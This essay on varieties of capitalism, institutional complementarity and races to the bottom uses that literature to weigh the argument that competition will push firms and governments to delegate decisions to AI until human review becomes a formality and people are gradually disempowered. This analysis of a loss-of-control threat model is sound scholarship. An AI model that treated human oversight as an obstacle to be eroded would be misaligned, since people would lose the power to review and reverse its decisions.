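# Varieties of Capitalism and the Persistence of National Institutions under Global Competition

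## The claim that rivalry forces convergence

Rich capitalist countries organize work and business in different ways. Most American employers settle pay on their own and can dismiss staff at short notice. Large German companies typically negotiate pay through an employers' association and share some decisions with elected worker representatives. Scholars of comparative political economy, which studies such differences, have argued for decades over whether they can last once countries trade freely and capital can move between them. According to the convergence thesis, they cannot, because competition makes countries' institutions more alike, usually by pushing them toward the cheapest or most effective form.

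A version of the thesis now appears in arguments about AI. Some researchers expect competition to push every firm and government to hand as many decisions as possible to AI systems, whatever the people involved would prefer. A skeptic can answer that scholars once made a similar forecast about strong labor protections, but Germany, the Nordic countries and some of their neighbors kept those protections while trading in open world markets. The strength of this answer depends on what survived in those countries, why it survived, and whether the same reasons would apply to AI.

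### The argument about AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument in detail. It describes how people could gradually lose influence over economies, states and cultures as AI replaces human participation, even if no AI system rebels. On this account, economies and states have served people tolerably well partly because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The paper argues that once machines can do the same jobs better or more cheaply, decision-makers at every level will feel pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who give in will eventually displace those who resist.

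Competition between firms is one channel for convergence. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. A company that insists on strict human oversight would then fall behind companies that cede substantial control, and might become unable to compete. Cost differences add to this pressure. A human expert takes years to train and cannot be copied, while another copy of an AI system requires only the computing power to run it. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social contributions and meet safety standards for human workers, whereas AI labor carries few equivalent costs. Stronger labor protections may therefore increase what employers save by replacing workers, unless the law also makes replacement difficult.

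The other channel is competition between states. A government that relies on people for defense, economic development or regulation may lose ground to governments willing to give AI more power, and the rewards for moving first look especially large in military applications, economic planning and diplomacy. However, some of the reasons Kulveit and colleagues give for governments to automate have little to do with foreign rivals. Automated administration may be cheaper and more consistent. Rulers may also like a bureaucracy that takes no bribes, builds no power base of its own and never refuses an order out of conscience. So some pressure to delegate to AI would remain even if international competition disappeared.

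A law requiring human oversight at every firm would keep domestic competitors from gaining by dropping it, but the same paper doubts that such a law would hold. Companies that profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and strikes lose much of their force when the employer can replace the strikers. The argument is based on incentives and supported by historical parallels such as oil-rich "rentier states", whose governments need little tax from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. It does not rest on measured losses by firms that kept people in charge.

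*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang 2025), a paper mainly about national security, briefly describes much the same process inside companies. They argue that businesses that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind those that accept it, and that attempts to maintain oversight only confirm that commerce now moves too fast for people to follow. Replacing human managers soon "seems inevitable", although nobody set out to surrender authority, because any other course brings an immediate economic disadvantage. They argue similarly that a military without AI would lose to one that has it, so governments come to depend on automated defense. Yet they also call for legal constraints on AI agents and for meaningful human control over AI-assisted military command, which suggests that they do not think the outcome is already settled.

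### How far delegation can go

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions that people used to make. These arrangements differ greatly in how much control people keep, so it helps to separate three grades. One example is the weekly staff rota in a warehouse.

- **Advice.** The system proposes a rota and a manager decides whether to use it.
- **Action under review.** The system issues the rota itself, but a manager or an employee representative can examine it and overturn it.
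- **Action nobody can reverse.** The system runs the rota and no person keeps a practical power to review or change it, whatever the organization chart shows.

Delegation is maximal only in the last case. Both papers warn that competition will bring firms and governments to this point, and describe how they could reach it without formally deciding to. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still cast the votes but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and even what the existing law is. Such advice may become very hard to refuse. Human review can also become a formality if the system's reasoning is too complex for people to follow and reviewers need other AI systems to check it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the final stage to the power grid, which a society could in principle switch off, but only with immense harm. By then essential markets and infrastructure run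 on AI, and people have lost the skills they would need to take over.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, are more cautious about the step from delegation to disempowerment. People who have delegated a great deal may still hold effective decision rights, be able to replace the system, and maintain institutions that can revise the arrangement. An argument that disempowerment would be permanent has to explain how these would stop offering a realistic way back. This seems right, and it means that rapid adoption of AI by nearly every company in an industry would not show that any of them had gone beyond letting it act under review.

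### The reply from labor protection

Skeptics doubt that competition will remove human decision-makers, because a similar prediction about worker protections failed. Job security, high negotiated wages and worker participation in company decisions all appear to cost money, so firms without them were expected to undersell firms that had them. Investors would then move their capital elsewhere, and governments would eventually give way. The coordinated economies of northern Europe nevertheless kept these protections.

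The term "coordinated" comes from Hall and Soskice's *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism* (2001), which distinguishes liberal from coordinated market economies. In a liberal market economy, such as Britain, firms coordinate mainly through markets, contracts and internal hierarchies. In a coordinated market economy, such as Germany, they rely more on associations, long-term relations and negotiated agreements. These are the ends of a spectrum, and every capitalist economy contains both kinds of coordination.

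When a stronger currency makes a country's exports more expensive abroad, British firms tend to pass the increase on to customers to protect their profits, while German firms tend to hold their prices and accept lower returns to protect their market share. Hall and Soskice attribute this difference to the institutions around the firms. A British firm needs current profits to raise capital and resist takeovers, and it can easily lay off workers if sales fall. A German firm's access to finance depends less on current profits, and it finds layoffs difficult. They add that such institutions may each increase the returns from the others, which would give firms a reason to keep them.

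The protections in the reply include codetermination, which is workers' legal right to take part in company decisions. They may exercise it through a works council or through seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees top managers. The employees of a workplace elect its works council, which has legal rights to receive information, to be consulted and, on some matters, to withhold consent. Bargaining coverage is the share of employees whose pay and conditions are set by a collective agreement, whether or not they belong to a union. It can be far higher than union membership. If one worker in five belongs to a union but the union's agreements bind the employers of four in five, coverage is 80 percent.

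Genschel and Seelkopf (2015), in *The Competition State*, examine a version of the convergence forecast from political scientists such as Philip Cerny and Bob Jessop. In this version, global markets force states to compete for mobile capital, only one policy response works, and the welfare state declines as a result. Genschel and Seelkopf point out that its proponents leave the mechanism vague. Competition might eliminate uncompetitive institutions directly, as in natural selection, or politicians and business leaders might come to believe that competition constrains them and push through reforms in response. The first mechanism leaves no room for choice, but evidence for it is hard to find. The second does leave room, because leaders can interpret the same constraint differently. Critics of the forecast note that mobile capital still flows into high-tax, heavily regulated countries such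 as Denmark.

The AI argument relies mostly on competition eliminating those who resist, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to happen eventually. Firms do go bankrupt, but states very rarely do anything equivalent, so the survival of national institutions under trade may be weaker evidence about individual companies than the skeptic would like.

Competition did change some policies, however. Genschel and Seelkopf compared taxes in 21 rich democracies between the late 1980s and the late 2000s. The average corporate tax rate fell from 46 to 29 percent, and the gap between the highest and lowest of four country groups shrank from 12 percentage points to 4. The Nordic group started with the highest rates, at 53 percent on average, and finished with the lowest, at 27. Yet total tax revenue stayed near 46 percent of GDP in the Nordic countries and near 31 percent in the mostly English-speaking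 group. Governments cut the tax that mobile companies could most easily avoid but preserved the overall size of the state. Genschel and Seelkopf acknowledge that the comparison is rough, and tax revenue is only indirect evidence about labor law. Still, the comparison suggests that the question of whether competition causes convergence is too broad.

### What convergence means

Part of the difficulty is that people use the word for several different things. The political scientist Colin Hay proposed a list of six in 2004, which Pierson and Humpage, in *Coming together or drifting apart?*, apply to income support in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Three of the six are central to the dispute over AI. Countries may face the same pressures, they may adopt the same policies, or they may end up with the same outcomes. (The remaining three concern the ideas through which governments understand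 a pressure, the language in which they justify their response, and the process that leads from one to the other.)

The three countries make a good test because their shared language, legal tradition and market-oriented approach to welfare should make them unusually prone to convergence. Pierson and Humpage find that the pressures on them became more similar between the mid-1990s and the mid-2010s, as populations aged and growth slowed after the financial crisis. All three governments came to encourage private saving, but their pension systems stayed different. New Zealand paid a universal state pension, while Australia combined a means-tested one with compulsory employer contributions to private funds.

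Support for children shows that similar policies can produce different outcomes. All three countries came to rely on tax credits as the main way of helping families. But Britain, which had the highest child poverty of the three in the mid-1990s, had clearly the lowest by about 2010. The main reason seems to be that the Labour government raised spending on child-related benefits and credits from 1.66 to 2.73 percent of GDP. Later British governments cut this support, so the advantage may not have lasted.

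Countries can converge while moving in opposite directions, and they can all liberalize without converging. Between 2001 and 2013, the share of former earnings that unemployed people received, averaged over five years and including housing and social assistance, fell from 59 to 52 percent in Australia and from 67 to 55 percent in New Zealand, but rose from 29 to 61 percent in Britain. Pierson and Humpage treat Britain's rise as a point of difference, but in their figures the gap between the most and least generous of the three countries shrank from 38 percentage points to 9.

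Hay (2004), in *Common trajectories, variable paces, divergent outcomes?*, argued that European countries were following a broadly common course at different speeds and with different degrees of enthusiasm, and that their outcomes were diverging. Hay gave more weight to European integration and monetary union than to world markets, and thought much of the pressure to converge was political in origin. Hay (2006), in *What's Globalization Got to Do with It?*, called the claim that globalization brings welfare cuts and convergence "empirically suspect", but warned that it could become something of a self-fulfilling prophecy as governments invoked it to justify reform. Something similar could plausibly happen with AI. A manager convinced that every competitor will soon delegate everything to AI may do so first, before losing any customers.

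These distinctions give both sides more to prove. Showing that firms everywhere face competitors who use AI is fairly easy, and showing that they all install similar systems may soon be easy too. Kulveit and colleagues need the much stronger claim about outcomes, that people in all these firms and states lose the power to review and reverse what the systems do. The skeptic has a similar problem with labor protection, because a law on works councils can remain in force for decades but do little for an employee whose workplace has never elected one.

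## Why firms may defend coordinated institutions

Hall and Soskice dispute the convergence thesis, which assumes that employers will press governments to remove labor protections once capital can move abroad. They argue that many German firms are profitable partly because of institutions that also restrict them. If they are right, foreign competition could give these firms more reason to defend those institutions.

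### The firm as a set of relationships

On this view, a company's ability to make and sell something at a profit depends on how well it deals with other people. Contracts cannot settle everything in these dealings. An engineer can keep useful knowledge from management or take it to a rival. A customer may demand a lower price once a supplier has bought special machinery to serve it. Hall and Soskice call these coordination problems, in which both sides would gain from cooperating but each has reason to fear that the other will not.

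They sort the problems into five spheres. In industrial relations, firms bargain over pay and conditions with their workforce and unions, alongside other employers. In vocational training, firms need skilled workers, and workers must decide which skills are worth years of effort. Corporate governance covers a firm's relations with investors, who want some assurance of a return. Relations between firms include joint research and dealings with suppliers, where sharing technical information carries a risk of exploitation. The fifth sphere is the firm's relations with its employees, who know things about the work that managers do not and can withhold both information and effort.

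Long-term cooperation in any of these spheres requires each party to trust that the others will keep their commitments. Hall and Soskice therefore look for institutions that spread information, monitor conduct, punish those who cheat and give the parties a place to deliberate. A firm cannot create such institutions alone, so it chooses a strategy that makes use of those in the country where it operates. This is why companies in different countries compete in different ways.

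### How German institutions supported one another

A German machine-tool maker in the 1990s, for example, might have depended on workers who knew its machines in detail. It would have wanted them to spend years learning skills that had little value elsewhere. They would have done so only if they expected to keep their jobs, and a works council with real authority over layoffs gave them reason to expect that.

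A firm that offers job security must keep paying workers in a recession, even when it cannot fully use them. It can afford this if its investors will accept low profits for a while. Hall and Soskice call such funding "patient capital" and attribute the patience to the quality of the investors' information. German companies owned shares in one another, were represented on one another's supervisory boards and belonged to the same industry associations. An investor inside this network could learn whether a firm with poor results had sound prospects, and a firm that misled its partners risked its reputation with all of them. Cross-shareholdings and regulation also made hostile takeovers very rare, so an outsider could not easily buy a firm while its shares were cheap and then dismiss the workforce.

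A firm that trains apprentices may lose them to a competitor that spends nothing on training and can therefore offer higher pay. Industry-wide bargaining reduces this risk by setting similar wages for similar skills. The employers' associations and unions that negotiate those wages also supervise the training. They press large firms to take apprentices, and they define skill categories for the whole industry so that an apprentice whom one firm does not keep can find work at another.

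Industry bargaining also makes skilled workers more willing to share what they know. An industry settlement gives them some assurance that they are already receiving the highest feasible pay. Without it, they might suspect that management would use their suggestions to get more work for the same money. Managers, in turn, need agreement from a supervisory board that includes employee representatives. This slows decisions, but it makes managers' promises more believable because managers cannot easily break them alone.

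Employers who rely on specialized skills have reason to support even unemployment benefits. When benefits replace a large part of the former wage, a machinist who loses a job can wait for another in the same trade instead of taking the first work available. This makes it safer for workers to train in the specialized skills these employers need.

These relations are examples of institutional complementarity, in which the presence of one institution raises the returns from another. Liberal economies have complementarities too. An American company whose funding depends on its current share price benefits from being able to cut staff quickly. Workers who expect to change employers acquire general skills that they can take with them, and engineers who move between companies bring new technology with them. Hall and Soskice accept, however, that some non-market institutions merely protect the income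 of insiders or make an economy less efficient.

### How trade could deepen national differences

David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage holds that countries gain from trade by specializing in what they produce relatively efficiently, even when a rival is better at everything. Economists traditionally traced these advantages to a country's supplies of land, labor and capital. But capital now moves easily across borders, and rich countries sell one another large quantities of similar goods, which differences in these supplies do not easily explain. Hall and Soskice propose that a country's institutions can also give it a comparative advantage, which they call comparative institutional advantage. A machine-tool maker can move its money abroad far more easily than the training system, associations and network of informed investors it relies on.

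Their main application is to innovation. Incremental innovation means continuous small improvements to existing products and processes, and it matters most for goods such as machine tools, engines and factory equipment. It should go well where workers are skilled enough to suggest improvements and secure enough to suggest ones that might change their own jobs. Radical innovation means entirely new products or major changes in production, as in biotechnology or software. Companies pursuing it benefit from being able to hire a team of specialists for an uncertain project, dismiss them if it fails, or buy another company that already has the technology. Coordinated economies should therefore specialize in incremental innovation and liberal ones in radical innovation.

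Hall and Soskice predict that as trade opens, German firms will sell more of the goods that German institutions help them make. More firms and workers will then hold "specific assets," such as a skill or a research partnership that would lose much of its value in another use. Both groups would suffer if the supporting institutions disappeared, so they form "cross-class coalitions" to defend them. In the United States and Britain, firms are competitive because people and money can move easily, so they respond to foreign rivals by asking for still more flexible markets. Hall and Soskice therefore expect global competition to produce extensive deregulation in liberal economies and much less in coordinated ones.

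Companies can also divide their activities between countries, which Hall and Soskice call institutional arbitrage. Nissan put design facilities in California, and German drug companies opened research laboratories in the United States. A German firm that can do its radical innovation in America has less reason to press its own government for American-style labor law. Some production will still move abroad for cheap labor. Hall and Soskice expect firms from liberal economies to move it more quickly, because poorer countries usually offer the market structures those firms already know how to use.

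In support, they cite changes in trade union membership between 1950–73 and 1985–92. The average share of employees in unions fell from 39 to 34 percent in four liberal economies and rose from 49 to 57 percent in ten coordinated ones. This evidence is weaker than the averages suggest, because membership rose in only five of the coordinated economies, Belgium and the four Nordic countries. The rise in Finland was from 41 to 88 percent. Membership fell in the other five, slightly in Germany and from 40 to 28 percent in the Netherlands. It also rose a little in Canada, a liberal economy.

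### A worked example

A small example shows how complementarity can protect institutions from competition. Suppose a country's labor relations and finance can each be either coordinated or liberal. Firms produce 10 units of value per worker each year when both are coordinated or both are liberal, but only 7 when one is coordinated and the other liberal. In the mixed cases, either long-term promises to workers clash with investors' demands for quick returns, or patient investors gain little from a workforce that keeps changing.

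Hall and Soskice's performance data give the equal scores some support. Average income per head between 1985 and 1997 was about $17,900 in the coordinated economies and $16,900 in the liberal ones. From 1985 to 1998 the liberal economies grew faster, at 3.2 percent a year against 2.3, but their average falls to about 2.5 percent without Ireland, which was booming.

Suppose a government in the coordinated country liberalizes finance but not labor relations. Value per worker drops from 10 to 7. Liberalizing labor relations first would cause the same drop. A reformer who considers changing only one institution at a time will conclude that the present arrangement is best, and so will a reformer in the liberal country who considers adding a single German institution.

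In the example, competition changes world markets in a way that adds a bonus *g* to value per worker for each liberal institution, perhaps because new technologies reward rapid hiring and firing. The table gives value per worker for three sizes of this bonus.

| Institutions | No bonus | *g* = 1 | *g* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinated | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One coordinated, one liberal | 7 | 8 | 11 |
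| Both liberal | 10 | 12 | 18 |

With a bonus of 1, the liberal pair is better by 2 units, but changing only one institution still loses 2, so the country stays coordinated. A single reform is an improvement only when 7 + *g* exceeds 10, so the bonus *g* must be more than 3. A shock could also make a single reform worthwhile, even without a bonus, if it reduced the value of the coordinated pair from 10 to below 7.

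Changing both institutions together has a much lower threshold. It yields 2*g*, so at a bonus of 1 it is worthwhile if it costs less than 2 units per worker a year. The obstacle is political, since the legislature, unions, employers and banks would have to act at about the same time. A patient government could also change one institution after the other. At a bonus of 1, this would cost 2 units a year while the institutions were mismatched and yield 2 a year afterwards, so the reform would pay for itself if the second step came soon and nobody undid the first.

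Complementarity can also encourage change. Once something has forced the first institution to change, the country stands at 8 with a bonus of 1. Going back would gain 2 units, but completing the change would gain 4, so complementarity now favors the second reform even though it discouraged the first. Hall and Soskice recognized that foreign investors and international mergers could weaken patient finance, and that the effects could spread to how firms treat their workers.

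### Evidence from growth rates

In the example, let *L* be 1 if labor relations are coordinated and 0 if they are liberal, and define *F* the same way for finance. With no bonus, value per worker is 10 − 3*L* − 3*F* + 6*LF*. Either coordinated institution alone lowers value per worker by 3, but when both are present, the last term, which statisticians call an interaction, makes up the loss. Complementarity predicts a positive interaction, and researchers can look for one in real economies.

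Hall and Gingerich (2009), in *Varieties of Capitalism and Institutional Complementarities in the Political Economy*, looked for institutional complementarity in the annual growth of income per head in 20 rich countries from 1971 to 1997. Nobody can observe coordination directly, so they inferred it from six indicators. For corporate governance they used the legal power of ordinary shareholders, the share of firms without a controlling shareholder, and the size of the stock market. For labor relations they used two ratings of how far unions and employers coordinate wages, and the share of employees who had held their jobs for less than a year. The two indices run from 0, where coordination happens mostly through markets, to 1, where it happens mostly through negotiation and long-term relations. The United States scored 0 on both, Austria 1 on both, and Germany 0.92 on labor relations and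 0.95 on corporate governance.

The dimensions underlying the two indices have an estimated correlation of 0.81. Countries that coordinate wages also tend to shield managers from the stock market, as the theory predicts.

Hall and Gingerich then estimated how the indices and their interaction relate to growth, controlling for initial income, foreign demand, inflation, terms of trade and the share of dependents in the population. The interaction was positive in all four main models. In one, the coefficients are −2.38 for coordination in corporate governance, −1.78 for coordination in labor relations and +4.00 for the interaction. By these estimates, a fully liberal economy with average values on the other variables would grow 2.99 percent a year. Growth would fall to 0.61 percent if only corporate governance became fully coordinated and to 1.21 percent if only labor relations did, but it would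 be 2.83 percent if both did. This closely resembles the pattern of 10, 7 and 10. The interaction was about as strong in 1985–97 as in 1971–84, which suggests that growing trade had not yet weakened it.

However, no country in the sample is close to the mixed cases. The largest difference between a country's two scores is 0.27, in Belgium. The growth rate of 0.61 percent is therefore an estimate for a hypothetical economy, extrapolated far beyond the data from a pattern among fairly well-matched countries. Supporters of the theory could answer that they would expect badly mismatched countries to be absent, but their absence still means that nobody has observed the full penalty.

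The indices are a more serious limitation. They rest on data from 1990 to 1995 and do not vary over time, so the study cannot show what happened to growth when a country changed one of its institutions. It also could not compare each country only with itself, a common way to remove the influence of lasting national features that the models leave out. The study has 538 yearly observations of growth but compares the institutions of only 20 countries. Hall and Gingerich repeated the analysis without the countries they thought hardest to classify and called the results "remarkably robust". The results mostly held, but in one of the four models the interaction loses statistical significance when either Denmark or Italy is left out. The evidence favors complementarity but does not establish its size or show that it caused the differences in growth.

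Hall and Gingerich also checked whether the two groups had grown more alike between the 1980s and the 1990s or early 2000s. The groups remained clearly different, as they concluded, but some gaps widened while others narrowed. The gap in the share of workers under collective agreements widened, because the share fell from 58 to 48 percent in liberal economies and only from 76 to 75 percent in coordinated ones. The gap in stock market size narrowed, with markets growing from 28 to 69 percent of GDP in coordinated economies and from 47 to 79 percent in liberal ones. The difference in the strictness of employment protection shrank by about a third, entirely because coordinated economies relaxed their rules. Defensive coalitions seem to have been more successful at preserving wage bargaining than at limiting the growth of financial markets.

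### The dispute over radical innovation

Hall and Soskice supported their claim about innovation with European Patent Office data on 30 fields of technology. For each field, they subtracted its share of the world's patents from its share of a country's patents, so a positive number indicates specialization. In both 1983–84 and 1993–94, Germany specialized in fields such as mechanical engineering, transport and machine tools. The United States showed nearly the opposite pattern, specializing in biotechnology, semiconductors, telecommunications and medical engineering.

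Comparing two countries cannot show much about two types of economy, because anything peculiar to the United States will look like a feature of liberal markets. The method also classifies patents by field, treating all those in biotechnology as radical and all those in machine tools as incremental, although an inventor can make a minor improvement to a drug or a major advance in machine tools.

Taylor (2004), in *Empirical Evidence Against Varieties of Capitalism's Theory of Technological Innovation*, tested the prediction on a wider set of countries and found that the data did not support it. The evidence in its favor depended heavily on including the United States, an outlier among the liberal economies. Akkermans, Castaldi and Los (2009), in *Do 'liberal market economies' really innovate more radically than 'coordinated market economies'?*, accepted that the original test was badly flawed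 and refined Taylor's analysis by adding measures of radicalness and comparing countries industry by industry. They found that the prediction fails as a general rule but holds in a substantial number of industries and for one important dimension of radicalness. In an earlier version of the study, based on patent citations, Akkermans, Castaldi and Los (2007) had reported that the prediction failed entirely. The result seems to depend a good deal on how researchers measure the radicalness of an invention.

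Hall (2015) reviews the dispute in *Varieties of Capitalism* and counts the 2009 study among those whose results broadly match the theory, "with some notable exceptions", which is a more favorable reading than the study's own conclusion. The sweeping version of the innovation claim looks wrong, or at best true mainly of the United States. The argument about why employers defend institutions can still hold, because it requires only that firms would lose some advantage without them. Hall and Soskice suggest that quality control could be another such advantage, since close relations with workers and suppliers help a firm maintain standards. But the innovation claim was their most developed account of what coordinated firms gain, and without it the advantage is harder to identify and measure.

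Other critics accept that liberal economies produce more radical inventions. In Hall's summary, Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier argued in 2012 that growth under the "cuddly capitalism" of coordinated economies ultimately depends on technology from the "ruthless capitalism" of liberal ones. In the example, a coordinated country could score 10 only while some other country remained liberal. Some economists replied that the Nordic countries produce radical innovations themselves. Even if Acemoglu and his colleagues are right, coordinated countries need not converge on the American model, because each can keep using inventions made elsewhere.

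### Who gains from coordination

Critics have also called the theory functionalist, meaning that it mistakenly explains institutions by their benefits. German employers may profit from apprenticeships today, but this does not show that anyone created them for that purpose, or that they will last as long as they are useful. The sociologist Wolfgang Streeck made this charge in 2009. Hall reports that Streeck drew on German experience to argue that coordinated capitalism was disappearing because the restless pursuit of profit wears away the shared norms on which such coordination depends.

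Hall replies that the original theory was never meant to explain where the types of capitalism came from, and that he and Kathleen Thelen argued in 2009 that reform depends on political coalitions and on who stands to benefit. The 2001 text partly supports him. Hall and Soskice reject the idea that firms build national institutions in search of efficiency, and note that the coalitions behind them often have different motives. They also say that shared understandings fade unless experience keeps confirming them, which is not far from Streeck's concern. But Hall's reply mainly covers the origins of institutions. The theory's prediction that they will persist does rely on their benefits, and it has to assume that the people who benefit can also protect them.

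According to Hall's summary, David Coates and Walter Korpi objected that the emphasis on alliances between employers and workers understates the basic conflict between capital and labor. Employers may accept works councils and industry agreements because unions and the law leave them little choice, and withdraw their support once they no longer have to give it. Michel Goyer's comparison of France and Germany, which Hall cites, offers some evidence that employers have a real interest in coordination. German firms were more reluctant than French ones to open themselves to takeovers, apparently because they had more to lose from disrupting their relations with employees.

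Hall and Soskice define complementarity by total returns and expressly set aside who receives them. In the worked example, suppose workers receive 7 of the 10 units and owners 3 when both institutions are coordinated. If liberalizing finance reduces the total to 7 but raises the owners' part to 4, the owners gain from a change that makes the country poorer. If they can impose it, the system shifts away from coordination even without a competitive bonus.

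Workers could still prevent this change by giving up 1.5 of their 7 units to the owners. They would keep 5.5 units, compared with 3 under the change, and the owners would have 4.5. Both sides would then defend the coordinated system, and its works councils and industry agreements would remain in place, but the workers' share of its output would have fallen from 70 to 55 percent.

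## Whether trade competition lowers labor standards

A government may weaken workers' rights, even if many employers are content with them, because it fears losing exports or investment to countries where those rights are weaker. The French statesman Jacques Necker outlined this argument in 1788. This worry later contributed to the creation of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets international labor standards.

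In a race to the bottom, governments lower labor standards because rival countries have lowered theirs, and each cut puts pressure on the next government. Regulatory chill is a milder effect, in which governments leave standards where they are but would have raised them if they had worried less about their competitors.

Falling labor standards alone do not establish a race to the bottom. Two governments might restrict strikes during the same recession without responding to each other. *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom* (Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi 2022) shows that labor practices worsened in many countries while trade and investment were growing. This makes a race plausible, but the countries may also have been reacting to a common cause. Regulatory chill, in which competition deters governments from raising standards, is even harder to detect because researchers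 would have to identify laws that governments would otherwise have passed.

### Why countries do not compete as companies do

Krugman (1994), in *Competitiveness*, argued that countries do not go out of business the way a company does when it cannot pay its workers, suppliers and lenders. Pepsi's success tends to come at Coca-Cola's expense, because the two companies sell almost nothing to each other's workers. Rich countries, however, are one another's main customers and suppliers. Growth in Europe gives American exporters a larger market and American consumers better or cheaper imports.

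Krugman checked the argument against US national accounts. If foreign rivals were holding down American living standards, the US would have to sell its exports ever more cheaply, and its purchasing power would grow more slowly than its output. Between 1959 and 1973, output and purchasing power per hour worked both grew by almost 1.9 percent a year. From 1973 to 1990, output per hour grew by 0.73 percent a year and purchasing power per hour by 0.65 percent, so weaker productivity growth at home explained 91 percent of the slowdown in purchasing power. He reported similar results for Japan and the European Community.

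Exports made up only about 10 percent of the American economy at the time, so the US figures are a poor guide to small countries that trade far more. Krugman also accepted that countries compete for status and power, and military rivals, unlike trading partners, can destroy a state.

ITIF (2011), a Washington technology policy institute, called Krugman's view misguided and argued that countries do compete, including in innovation. It noted that the United States ranked last among 40 countries and regions in improving its innovation competitiveness over the previous decade. But this ranking does not show that progress elsewhere made Americans poorer. *The 'dangerous obsession' with cost competitiveness* argues more modestly that policymakers never understood "competitiveness" quite as Krugman assumed, and that the term's link with protectionism was weaker than he thought.

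### A rule that raises costs by a tenth

A country also differs from a company in that its wages and currency can adjust. Suppose two countries, Home and Foreign, make machines and cloth using only labor. Home needs 10 hours to make a machine and 10 to make a bale of cloth, while Foreign needs 30 and 15. Home is more productive in both goods, but its advantage is greater in machines.

Foreign is the much larger economy and makes both goods, so its costs determine world prices. At a Foreign wage of $10 an hour, a machine sells for $300 and a bale of cloth for $150. Home does best by making only machines and importing cloth. Its employers can pay $30 an hour because 10 hours of work produce a $300 machine. At that wage, a bale made in Home would cost $300, twice the world price.

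Home's government now passes a safety rule that raises the labor needed for either good by 10 percent, to 11 hours.

| | Foreign | Home before the rule | Home after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per machine | 30 | 10 | 11 |
| Hours per bale of cloth | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| Bales given up to make one machine | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hourly wage | $10 | $30 | $27.27 |
| Bales that an hour's pay buys | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

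Home still gives up one bale of cloth to make a machine and Foreign gives up two, so Home still exports machines and imports cloth. But employers who kept paying $30 an hour would have costs of $330 per machine and find no buyers. The wage has to fall by about 9 percent, to $27.27, and an hour's pay then buys about 9 percent less of either good. Workers may still prefer the new arrangement if they value the extra safety more than the lost pay.

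If Home has its own currency, a fall in the exchange rate can take the place of a negotiated pay cut. Suppose Home's workers earn 30 crowns an hour and a crown is initially worth $1. After the rule, exports drop and foreigners need fewer crowns, so the crown falls to about 91 cents. A machine that costs 330 crowns to make then sells for $300 again. Workers still earn 30 crowns an hour, but a bale of imported cloth now costs them 165 crowns instead of 150.

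If Home were large enough to affect world prices, foreign buyers would bear some of the cost, because Home would produce fewer machines and their price would rise. Im and McLaren (2023), in *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, model this effect for standards on working conditions. In their model, a standard that makes production 10 percent costlier reduces real income in a closed economy by about 10 percent. When countries share production, each can pass part of the cost to consumers abroad, so governments choose stricter standards than would be best for the world as a whole.

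### Where the adjustment fails

The example depends on the rule affecting both industries equally. Suppose Home can also make a pump in 10 hours and sell it for $280. Before the rule, pump makers can pay only $28 an hour, so everyone works in machines. If the rule covers both products, machine makers can pay $27.27 and pump makers $25.45, so workers stay where they are. But if the rule covers only machines, pump makers can still pay $28. Workers move to the pump factories and the machine industry disappears. Home as a whole loses less than under the general rule, but the owners of machine factories have a strong reason to lobby against the narrower one.

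A shared currency removes the easiest form of adjustment. If Home and Foreign both used dollars, either the $30 wage would have to fall to $27.27 or prices and wages in Foreign would have to rise. Workers and unions usually resist cuts in money wages, so machine makers might lose sales and dismiss staff for years before pay adjusted. Krugman gives an example of how easily people overlook the exchange rate. In 1993 the British prime minister, John Major, showed other European leaders a chart on which European labor costs had risen faster than American and Japanese ones. The journalist Sam Brittan pointed out that the figures ignored exchange rates, and that the relative rise disappeared once they were included.

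Chinese cities use the same currency and compete for the same investors. Li estimates that when other main Chinese cities lower their minimum wages by 1 yuan, a city lowers its own by 0.7 to 3.2 yuan. Enforcement follows a similar pattern. A one-point increase in other cities' violation rates raises a city's own rate by 0.4 to 1 point. The upper part of the wage range is hard to believe, because cuts would then grow as they spread from city to city. Still, these results suggest that places sharing a currency and a pool of investors are more likely to undercut one another than Home and Foreign in the example.

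Mobile capital causes a further problem for standards meant to give workers part of investors' return, as stronger bargaining rights often are. Investors who can earn the full return in another country have no reason to accept less. The safety rule in the example is different because it uses up labor, and workers can pay for it through lower wages.

### How many countries could take the factory

Im and McLaren (2021), in *Foreign Direct Investment, Global Value Chains, and Labor Rights*, model this competition for investment. A multinational must spend a fixed sum, which it cannot recover, before it can produce in a host country. Once it has invested, its workers can bargain for part of the surplus it earns over its running costs. Laws on unions and strikes determine their share. Governments announce these laws first, and companies then compare countries before investing.

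A company calculates its profit in each country as (1 − *b*)*R* − *F* − *e*, where *R* is the surplus, *b* is the workers' share of it, and *F* is the fixed cost common to all hosts. The term *e* is an extra cost or saving specific to that company in that country. It varies evenly over a range of width *D*, so some companies will stay in a country even when its laws are a little less favorable to them.

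Suppose *D* is as large as *R* and all host countries begin with the same laws. A country that raises its workers' share by one percentage point then loses roughly 1 percent of all the companies in the world, however many hosts there are. With two hosts, each starts with half the world's companies, so the country loses about 2 percent of its own. With twenty hosts, each starts with 5 percent of the world's companies, so the country loses about 18 percent of its own.

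The best share of the surplus for a government to set for workers falls accordingly. If *R* stays constant and one ignores effects on prices and on how many companies enter the industry, this share is *b* = *D*/(*NR*), where *N* is the number of hosts. When *D* equals *R*, workers get half the surplus with two hosts and 5 percent with twenty. The share also approaches zero in the full model as the number of hosts grows.

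In the model, cheaper transport and communication do not lower labor standards. Companies move more of their work abroad, and goods become cheaper everywhere. What workers gain from stronger rights and what the country loses when companies leave rise by the same proportion in real terms, so no government has a reason to change its laws. More trade alone therefore does not set off a race to lower standards, but the arrival of many new competitors for the same factories could.

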